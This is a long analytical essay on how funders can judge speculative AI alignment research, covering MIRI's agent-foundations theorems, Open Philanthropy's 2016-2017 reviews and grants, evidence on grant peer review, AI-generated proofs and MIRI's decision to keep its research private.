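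The theorem was therefore strong evidence that MIRI could make progress on its own agenda, but much weaker evidence that the agenda was relevant. Dewey was still sceptical of the agenda's relevance in 2017, when the paper was already public.

### The Löbian obstacle

Some of the most informative theorems in agent theory are negative. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty for agents that require proof before acting.

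Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a better successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both use the same proof system, the agent has to prove that its own system can be trusted.

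Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a system of the usual kind can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. The principle the agent needs would give it that premise for every S, including the statement that the most dangerous action available is safe. An agent with complete trust in its own proofs could therefore prove anything. The agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system, but then the successor must give its own successor an even weaker one.

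One reviewer suggested a simple workaround: adding extra axioms of trust up to some finite depth. With 100 such axioms, an agent could approve a chain of 100 successors. Soares replied that this helps in a sense but misses the underlying problem, since MIRI didn't plan to run agents with a fixed amount of self-trust. MIRI thought the obstacle arose because the best available models of abstract reasoning broke down when the reasoner had to think about itself.

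In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited form of self-trust into HOL, software for writing and checking proofs. In Soares's view, this demonstrated that useful self-reference is possible in practice, although Gödel's theorems rule it out in full generality. The work was still far from an actual AI system. Nobody had used the method to verify a self-modifying program, and the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

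Whether the obstacle matters for real AI systems depends on how they reason. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers expected probabilistic reasoners to avoid it if they judged their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares largely agreed, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. They disagreed about whether someone needed to turn that intuition into mathematics. Soares thought that a practical method probably won't work well if it approximates something that fails in principle.

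"Logical Induction" proved part of the intuition that a reasoner can trust its later self. If a logical inductor conditions on later giving a statement a probability above 90%, then in the long run its present probability for the statement will be at least about 90%. It can trust its later judgement in this sense without proving that judgement infallible, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. But a logical inductor only has beliefs, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to decide whether to build a successor with its own goals.

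The Löbian obstacle is a good example of a clear negative result because anyone can check exactly which kind of agent it rules out, and it gave later researchers a specific problem to avoid. It is weak evidence that systems such as today's language models are dangerous, since they don't require a proof before they act.

### Natural latents and grains of truth

Two theorems from 2025 are close to other problems on Soares's list, and they have different kinds of modelling gap.

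In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell asked when two reasoners must share a concept. This bears on what goals refer to, because people who tell an AI system to protect something need its model of the world to contain that thing. The paper considers two reasoners who make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

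Suppose somebody flips a bent coin 2,000 times, and Ann's hidden variable is the coin's bias. If Ann knows the bias, the first 1,000 flips don't help her predict the rest. She could also estimate the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points from either batch of 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. They proved that if Bob's hidden variable also makes the two batches independent once it is known, it must contain the information in Ann's.

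The proof is short when both features hold exactly. Either batch alone then determines Ann's variable. Given Bob's variable, the batches are independent, but they always give the same value for Ann's variable. This is possible only if Bob's variable determines that value.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved that small departures from the conditions cause only small errors in the translation, which matters because even the coin satisfies them only approximately. They showed that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation. But they assume that both reasoners make the same predictions, which is at best roughly true of a person and an AI system. They don't show that concepts such as harm or honesty are natural latents, or how to find natural latents inside a neural network. Researchers could test parts of this on current models, for example by checking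 whether networks that make similar predictions have hidden variables that translate into one another.

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2025) worked on a problem in game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had made famous in 1993. A player can learn to predict her opponents if she initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies they are using. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to guarantee when every player is learning. If Ann considers every strategy that a computer could follow, her best response to that mixture may be too complex for any computer to follow. In that case, if Bob reasons as she does, neither of them considers the strategy the other is using.

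MIRI researchers and Jan Leike offered a solution in 2016, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can consult the device, and it avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases, much as continuous trading avoids paradox in logical induction. Wyeth and colleagues used the device to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable one and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about that class. They proved that players who act on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. This holds in any computable environment, even one the players don't know at the start.

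"Limit-computable", in the title of their paper, describes the remaining gap. A program can produce better and better approximations of the strategies, and each answer eventually stops changing, but in general nobody can tell when it has. As with logical induction, the theorem doesn't bound how long a real agent would take. The conclusion also seems to have little to do with safety, since many Nash equilibria are bad for everyone. The theorem is progress towards a theory of agents that model one another, but someone would still have to show how to make those agents behave well.

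### What makes a theorem a good sign?

The difficulty of proving a theorem mostly reflects the team's ability, because a team can spend years on a hard problem that leads nowhere. Mathematicians still often admire theorems for their difficulty, and Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers to consider difficulty, along with novelty and significance, when they assessed MIRI's papers.

Soares thought that MIRI's most interesting results came from problems that weren't especially hard but suited no established field. If he was right, judging results by their difficulty would underrate this kind of work. But a team working on unimportant problems also produces easy results that suit no established field.

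Yudkowsky went further in a 2016 note, which Soares published as an appendix to his reply to the reviewers. He thought a hard-looking proof from MIRI was a sign that the team was still "flailing around". He argued that a technique people can use in a safe AI system will probably have a simple core, about three paragraphs long, that will seem obvious to a reviewer who hasn't struggled with the problem for five years. He compared this to causal models, where the central idea is simple although Judea Pearl had many complicated things to prove about it. He expected the complicated parts not to carry over to real AI systems.

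In Yudkowsky's account, much of the value comes before any theorem. He described a progression that starts with people joking about how dangerous it might be to hold an AI's off switch. Then someone realises that making an AI indifferent to the switch is an open problem, someone later solves it for agents with unlimited computing power, and much later someone makes a solution work in practice. He counted Armstrong's failed proposal as a lot of progress because it could stop future students from repeating the same mistake.

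The note is a useful warning against rewarding impressive mathematics, but it's hard to apply as a test because trivial ideas also have simple cores and seem obvious afterwards. If 80% of the ideas that eventually matter look obvious in hindsight, and 60% of the worthless ones do too, then looking obvious has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. A funder could get a much better signal by giving the problem to several capable outsiders for a week before showing them the answer. If they all fail, or confidently propose something that doesn't work, and then find the answer obvious, the idea was probably worth having.

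The 2016 paper on logical induction runs to well over 100 pages, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the criterion in one sentence, which says roughly that no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits. The argument for natural latents is also very short. Both have the form Yudkowsky was hoping for, but that isn't evidence that either will be useful in a safe AI system.

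Generality matters more in alignment than in many other fields because nobody knows how future AI systems will work, and a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to cover them. Garrabrant and colleagues could replace their polynomial-time traders with faster and simpler ones, or replace mathematical statements with the pixels of a webcam image, and the same method would still work. But a theorist can also gain generality by proving a weaker conclusion. The theorem on grains of truth covers every computable environment, but it doesn't guarantee anything by a particular date.

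Use by others is harder to fake, since people outside a programme have little reason to spend months on an idea that doesn't help them. Logical induction has some of this support. In 2016 MIRI reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found the paper important and theoretically interesting. The 2024 paper on betting calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and restates its algorithm in new notation. Both are evidence that the theorem matters to theorists. Garrabrant and colleagues also expected economists and game theorists to be able to use logical inductors in place of models that assume perfect reasoning. If many did, that would be stronger evidence, because they would be using the idea for their own purposes.

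The strongest sign would be a theorem's use in building or checking an AI system, which Dewey said was missing from this whole line of research. But outsiders usually start using a theorem late, and a funder who waits for that may be ten years behind the theorem. For recent work, she has to rely on the weaker signs and her own view of the definitions.

### When AI systems write the proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

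Automatic checking makes one part of the signal, the correctness of the proof, much more reliable. An error in the main theorem on prover-estimator debate went uncorrected for about a year, and MIRI had to clarify one of its 2016 proofs after an outside reviewer found gaps in it. Lean would not have accepted either original proof. A funder without mathematical training can now be nearly as confident as a specialist that a formal proof is correct.

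A reader can't be as confident that the formal statement means what the paper claims in English as she can be that the Lean proof is correct. Someone has to translate "efficient trader" or "safe agent" into Lean, and a small mistake can produce a theorem that is true but about something else. In agent theory, people still have to read those definitions carefully.

The same tools make a theorem weaker evidence of a team's ability. In the earlier example, a proof raised the funder's estimate from 5% to about 9.5%. Suppose that AI assistance raises the chance of a proof from 60% to 90% if the programme is on track, and from 30% to 80% if it isn't. A proof now raises her estimate only to about 5.6%. Failure to produce a proof lowers it to about 2.6% rather than 2.9%, because a team with such help has fewer other explanations for failing, and the theorem may be false.

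The number of theorems a group publishes also becomes a much weaker sign of progress when models can generate proofs. A group that can generate hundreds of proofs can publish the handful that happen to sound relevant to safety, so a funder should ask how many it generated and how it chose among them. Difficulty is a weaker sign too, because the length of a proof is little evidence of how much anybody understood if a model can find a long proof overnight.

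AI systems could also help with the harder task of judging definitions. Before proposing a definition of a trustworthy agent, a team could write the properties it wants in Lean, as Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their 17 properties in ordinary mathematics. It could then ask a model to prove or refute each property for every candidate definition, and to search for absurd agents that satisfy the definition. This might have refuted Armstrong's definition within an afternoon. A definition that survived hundreds of such attacks would be better supported than one that a single friendly colleague had examined, although a model can only test the properties that somebody thought to write down.

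Models could replace the outsider in testing whether an idea was obvious. If several strong models are given the problem but not the solution and fail to suggest the core idea, it probably wasn't obvious beforehand. The test works only for ideas too recent to be in the models' training data. It would take a few hours and cost much less than hiring reviewers.

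## Expert review of speculative work

Funders usually ask experts to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, which software that checks the proof can't do. This is awkward for a long-shot programme because most of the people who understand its problems well are working on it, and experts from neighbouring fields have their own views on which problems matter.

Open Philanthropy ran into this difficulty in 2016, when it considered a large grant to MIRI. It published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and Nate Soares published the forecasts he had made before the papers went out for review.

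### Twelve reviewers and 100 hours

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty: the two papers that led to logical induction ("Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"), an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-trust in the proof software HOL.

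Open Philanthropy asked eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) how well argued, novel and difficult the results in MIRI's papers were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. It asked its four technical advisers how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit, and to what extent further work of this kind would help with the risks from AI. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. These questions clearly separate ability, progress on the agenda and relevance.

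Two advisers read each of the four written papers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at the time, so no outsider reviewed it. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and talked to people there many times. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

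Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff when choosing papers for the review, because it wanted to know whether MIRI's next hire would do something valuable. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have contributed to. This made sense for a funder deciding whether to pay for more researchers, but it made the papers a worse guide to what MIRI had achieved overall.

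### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might support. Most reviewers in both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' discussion by comparing all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get much more done in that time.

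The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Their judgement depended on how AI would develop as well as on the papers themselves, and that scenario looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. One reason was that it doubted its own assessment. MIRI had worked on these problems for years while few others did, and it was hard to find people clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

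Most of the other reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, and had brought useful people into the field. Its staff thought about AI risk differently from other groups and had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also chose a sum that it felt would accurately signal that it valued MIRI but did not want to fund everything MIRI asked for.

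A grant can therefore be very weak evidence of progress. Someone who knew only that a careful funder had spent months evaluating MIRI and then given it half a million dollars would probably have concluded that the research was going well.

### What Soares expected

Before sending out the papers, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI how reviewers would react. Soares estimated the chances that they would rate each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with what they wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviews of Kosoy's unfinished draft are not public, but Open Philanthropy described them as very mixed.

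| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, who was very positive |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical, who doubted some of the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

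His percentages imply an expected 0.66 good reviews among the five public reviews by outsiders, and there was one. It was for the HOL paper, which he had thought less likely to do well than "Inductive Coherence" or "Optimal Predictors". The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, and called the results "an important milestone" in analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves.

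Soares was better at predicting what reviewers would complain about. He expected them to find "Inductive Coherence" well written and correct but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what it was for. One outside reviewer did find it clear and apparently correct, but gave five reasons to doubt that it was useful. For "Asymptotic Convergence", he expected reviewers to say that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications from online learning, the study of algorithms that make predictions as data arrive. An outside reviewer and an adviser both said this.

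Soares had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws or called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. But one outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem relied on, and wrote that the results could not be established as they stood, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Another was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

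### Fair warning or excuse?

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. A funder should be wary of such a warning, because a group that had achieved nothing could give the same one and also be right. The warning's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the research is good.

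The warning doesn't make MIRI's claim untestable, though. If MIRI was right that criticism was only weak evidence against progress, praise had to be stronger evidence for it. Suppose a funder gives a programme a 40% chance of having made real progress, and accepts that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had and 90% of the time if it hadn't. Unimpressed reviewers should then lower her estimate only to about 37%, but impressed ones should raise it to about 57%.

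Soares's percentages give only one of the two numbers this calculation needs. They describe the reactions he expected, believing that MIRI had made progress. The funder also needs to know what reactions he would have expected if it hadn't. If a programme can't name any reaction that would be much more likely in one case than in the other, she can conclude that the review would be a waste of money.

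MIRI's warning also implies that reviewers should think better of the work as they come to understand it. The evidence from 2016 is mixed. Christiano was relatively optimistic, as MIRI would predict, but he had collaborated with MIRI. Dewey had the most time and still was not convinced. With more reviewers, a funder could ask each for a rating after five hours and again after 50, and see which way the ratings moved.

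### Were the reviewers too far from the work?

Soares later said in a forum discussion that Dewey's doubts had surprised him, and he took the blame for much of the misunderstanding. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, which revealed many places where the two had been talking past each other. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's ideas back to him far more often. This is an easy precaution for any review of unfamiliar work.

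He also thought that reviewers had judged how hard each result was to prove once somebody had the right question. The proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by an earlier step, when Scott Garrabrant noticed that the simple methods in the two papers conflicted. Another commenter considered the comparison with a graduate student unfair for a similar reason. The commenter would be ecstatic to get something like MIRI's output from a bright student left alone to work on AI safety for one to three years.

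One of the reviewers answered that they had cared about the quality of the theory as well as the difficulty of the proofs. The public reviews support this. An outside reviewer who found "Inductive Coherence" uninteresting still identified one of the main weaknesses of the approach. The reviewer asked why the paper's properties were the right ones to want, and suspected that nobody could work out in general how close an early probability was to its final value. Later that year, MIRI's own paper on logical induction proved a closely related limit on its algorithm.

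But some reviewers were clearly too unfamiliar with the work to judge it well. One suggested that MIRI should have tried a very simple standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares pointed out that the paper contains an example designed to show that this method fails. An adviser who reviewed "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood and misjudged the result.

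A critic of MIRI thought the appeal to distance was more damaging than the reviews. Open Philanthropy had involved two people who had previously worked with MIRI, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda, and academics with relevant expertise had read the papers. If all of this was not enough, the critic wrote, MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The criticism is too harsh if Soares is right about how badly he explained things, but it is a fair warning, because researchers can't ask funders to wait indefinitely for somebody qualified to appreciate their work.

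Some of the trouble arose because neither side had handled the choice of papers well. Soares had given "Asymptotic Convergence" only an 8% chance of impressing an outside reviewer, and he regarded it and "Inductive Coherence" as a single result. He had given MIRI's paper on the grain of truth, which he also listed, at least a 40% chance, but Open Philanthropy did not review it. The reviewers therefore spent their time on papers that MIRI expected to look weak when read separately.

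### The reviewer who changed the decision

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew its grant to MIRI after a year. It planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and said renewal then would probably require a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for MIRI's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new benefit.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its first grant and meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy, this researcher was interested in AI safety, and both the machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. It had never found anyone else with such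 a reputation who was as excited about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly, since it had made several other AI safety grants by then.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given its advisers' opinions, that MIRI's research was valuable, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". These attitudes are compatible under hits-based giving, because a review that raises the estimated chance of an enormous success from 1% to 3% triples the expected value of the grant.

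One sceptic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably, and conceded when the new grant came out.

A philosopher of science objected that Open Philanthropy's published explanation for the grant was extremely short for such a large sum. When the philosopher asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy answered that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The philosopher wanted a panel instead of a single reviewer, because one person's bias or blind spot can go unnoticed. The philosopher also proposed an open call for projects, with further funding depending on what the first grant had achieved.

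Defenders replied that panels suit established fields, but Open Philanthropy was trying to build a new one where it wasn't clear who the experts were. They also said the 2016 write-up already contained most of the case, so the short explanation only had to cover what had changed. In their view, organisations use panels mainly to make decisions easier to defend.

The defenders are probably right that averaging several opinions would have been a poor way to find a hit, but that doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy. A page summarising the reviewer's arguments, without the name, would have let other people check whether the praise was for the mathematics or for its usefulness in making AI safe, which Open Philanthropy had doubted most in 2016. The three-year grant also ran past the date of the planned reassessment, so MIRI received the money for that period without having to meet the conditions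 set in 2016.

How much weight one enthusiastic review deserves depends on how many people Open Philanthropy asked, which it did not say. Twelve people had reviewed MIRI's work the year before. If each of 13 reviewers had a 5% chance of loving worthless work, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them did. But few people meet all three of Open Philanthropy's criteria, and if it asked only two or three of them, a single rave review would be much stronger evidence.

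### What experts can and can't judge

Some of the judgements in Open Philanthropy's collected reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence" can be checked, so the reviews are a small test of what experts are good at.

The outside reviewers judged correctness well. One found gaps that MIRI had missed in a proof and explained a way to close them. The reviewers also judged difficulty fairly well. One thought a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. MIRI's proof took less than a week, so the first estimate of the basic work was too long and the second too short.

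Novelty was harder to judge. One outside reviewer listed nine earlier works related to learning from delayed feedback, and said the theorem in one of them already covered delays of unlimited length. The other believed MIRI's paper was the only one to consider such delays. Both were experts, but they seem to have known different parts of the literature. A careful search could have settled the point, so this kind of disagreement needn't worry a funder much.

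Both advisers who reviewed the HOL paper doubted that its problem would matter for real AI systems, which they didn't expect to reason by proving theorems. One still rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research. This adviser considered most of that research speculative and thought mathematical reasoning might turn out to be a useful analogy for what practical systems do. The other adviser rated the work as less promising than usual.

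Nobody could resolve this by reading the paper more closely, because the advisers were forecasting what kind of AI people would build. Their forecasts have looked right so far, which counts in their favour, but the forecasts came from their view of AI, and the computer science professors had no special advantage in making them. A funder who asks a logician whether a theorem will help make superintelligence safe is relying on the logician's authority in logic to settle a question outside that field.

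### Evidence from larger funders

Other funders have far more data on how well reviewers do. Expert panels score applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and researchers can compare the scores with what the funded projects produced.

In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations. This held after accounting for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, career stage and institutions, so the panels weren't simply rewarding famous names. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, grants with scores 10 points worse were also 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent.

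Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 NIH grants that had scored in the top 20%. They chose these because the NIH now funds so few applications that panels mostly have to choose between good ones. Among these grants, the scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity.

The two results are compatible. Reviewers' scores contain some information on average, but a funder learns very little from a small difference between two strong applications. If scores and citations both followed bell curves and were related as weakly as Fang and colleagues found, the better-scoring of two grants would also be the more cited one about 53% of the time.

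Reviewers also often disagree. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a study of nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, where a standard measure of agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.37. At the Austrian Science Fund, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.55. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement about how the proposals differ. Better-matched reviewers may not help much, since Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found mostly small effects of expertise, experience and other factors in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders.

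The exception is the European Union's Marie Curie programme, where reviewers agreed very closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* suggests that this may partly reflect the quality of the proposals. About three experts discussed each proposal until they reached a consensus, but they had mostly agreed beforehand.

In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether 81–82% of the weaker applications deserved funding, but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap is probably because reviewers rarely give top marks, so two of them seldom give them to the same application. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. If reviewers of speculative alignment research are similar, a funder can rely on them to spot a poor proposal but not to agree on which of the good ones is exceptional.

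Reviewers may also penalise work for being novel. In an experiment that randomly assigned medical researchers to proposals, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Both findings bear on MIRI's complaint. Outsiders may have scored its work lower because it was strange, but people from neighbouring fields might have been just as harsh on work closer to their own.

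This evidence probably makes review look more reliable than it would be for long-shot alignment research. Biomedical reviewers have seen how thousands of earlier projects turned out, with citations as at least a rough measure of success, while alignment reviewers have had almost no feedback on whether projects were relevant. The NIH studies also can't show how the rejected applications would have done, and in a search for rare hits, the reviewers' worst mistake may be one they turned down.

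### Getting more out of a review

*Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak applications and a random draw decides among the rest. This is reasonable if reviewers can recognise poor work but can't rank good work. It fits alignment less well, because alignment funders often choose between a handful of groups with very different theories of what would help. Treating those groups as equally promising would ignore whatever the funder knows about relevance.

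Funders can make better use of disagreement by asking reviewers for probabilities. Suppose ten reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. The first gets a 3 from everybody and the second gets nine 2s and a 5, so the first wins with an average of 3 to 2.3. If the funder instead asks for the chance of an enormous success, everybody might give the first proposal 5%, while nine reviewers give the second 1% and the tenth gives it 60%. The second then wins with an average of 6.9% to 5%. ARPA-E's programme directors, who tended to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed, may have been acting on a similar idea. The funder should still ask the tenth reviewer for reasons, since the reliability of this average depends almost entirely on whether that person is well calibrated. *Registered report protocol* makes the related point that some disagreement is desirable, because reviewers with different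 expertise notice different things.

Funders today have adopted parts of this approach. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has its staff forecast their grants' odds of success and track the forecasts, which could eventually show whose judgement of speculative work to trust. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project publishes the questions it wants answered and explains how they bear on safety. The funder is then responsible for judging relevance, and a complexity theorist who reviews an answer only has to judge whether it is correct, new and difficult to obtain.

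AI systems could take over some expert review, and people can test them on problems where somebody already has the answer. Researchers could ask a model to find the error in the 2025 theorem about prover-estimator debate, as long as the model's training data ends before the corrected version came out. They could also plant errors in sound proofs for a model to find, or ask it to find the earlier papers that one of MIRI's two reviewers knew about and the other didn't.

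Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about relevance. A model can give a fluent opinion on whether a theory of agents will matter for superintelligence, but it has learned from the same arguments that divided Dewey and Soares. Asking it ten times would not be like asking ten independent experts, because any bias it had would appear in all ten answers. A funder could still ask a model for the strongest case against her own view of a programme and take the best objections to the researchers before deciding.

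## Judging progress when the research is not published

In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018), so outside reviewers would have much less to read. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction so far to the worry that openness can be dangerous. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data on the consequences.

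Two years after adopting its policy of keeping research private, MIRI gave up on the main project the policy covered. Outsiders can now compare what MIRI said during the project with how it ended.

### A project to become less confused

The private work had begun in 2017. Nearly all modern AI relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors. MIRI thought this produced systems too opaque to align, and wanted a different foundation that was transparent from the start. Its researchers and engineers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions. They didn't expect to compete with ordinary machine learning soon, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work.

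They hoped to gain "deconfusion", MIRI's word for becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Nate Soares gave the example of infinity. As a child he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians found better concepts, which any student can now learn.

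Researchers can become less confused without producing anything an outsider would recognise as a result. Soares conceded that others would, for the moment, have to detect MIRI's deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He was less excited by the logical induction algorithm than by the fact that people could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could do a few years earlier. This suggests that an outsider can judge progress by asking what a team can write down now that it couldn't before, provided the team lets the outsider see it.

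### Do the reasons for privacy hold up?

MIRI's most serious reason for not publishing was that its insights might speed up AI capabilities. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it couldn't do this kind of harm. Probability theory can't itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

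The worry was reasonable, though MIRI granted that it mattered less if deep learning was already close to very capable AI, because new ideas would then have little time to influence the field. AI has since advanced through deep learning, so the danger was probably smaller than MIRI feared. In an earlier case, MIRI anxiously checked whether logical induction was dangerous before releasing it in 2016, and two years later Soares wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using it. Two years without uptake is only weak reassurance about insights whose effects might take a decade to appear.

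The risk that findings could help someone build a more capable AI is a reason to withhold them, but not a reason to withhold whether the team met its goals. Reporting "We reached four of this year's six goals" would not help anyone build such an AI.

Another reason was that people think better in private. MIRI's researchers noticed that they avoided ideas whose effects on capabilities they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. In the comments under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), one reader recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea.

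The evidence for this comes from reports by people who knew what the retreats were meant to achieve. MIRI (2020) later acknowledged that much of the energy at such events presumably comes from their novelty and short length, though it doubted that this was the whole explanation. Even if the effect is large, it only requires privacy while people are thinking. A team could talk in private and decide a year later what to publish. MIRI's policy allowed this, but the default was not to publish, so somebody had to make the case for each release.

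MIRI also wanted to save the time it takes to explain unfinished ideas. Soares compared its research to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but couldn't express it mathematically. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell did this by reading Faraday. Soares also wrote that the researchers became less confused by writing the logical induction paper. If so, when MIRI skipped exposition, it also skipped some research.

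Explaining early ideas still takes a lot of effort, and Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. Readers of the announcement were more concerned about newcomers. One said that a bright student who might join in five years would benefit even from rough fragments. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, understood the decision but thought it would be frustrating to spend the dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

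MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, would get less feedback, and would do less to help researchers elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI planned to offset only the first of these. Tighter funding was part of the reason it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier.

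### What outsiders heard

From 2018 to 2020, outsiders had MIRI's own yearly statements about the private research, along with figures for hiring and spending.

| When | What MIRI said about the private research | People and money |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Nobody there expected it "to die soon", and some hoped it would open a way to all the basic alignment problems | Aimed to hire about ten research staff by the end of 2019 |
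| Review of 2018 | Progress was "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI would have liked | Raised just over $5.1 million and spent just over $3.75 million |
| December 2019 | Steady progress, but slower than expected and with disappointing concrete results | Had added eight research staff in two years and spent around $6 million that year |
| December 2020 | The project had "largely failed" | Expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year |

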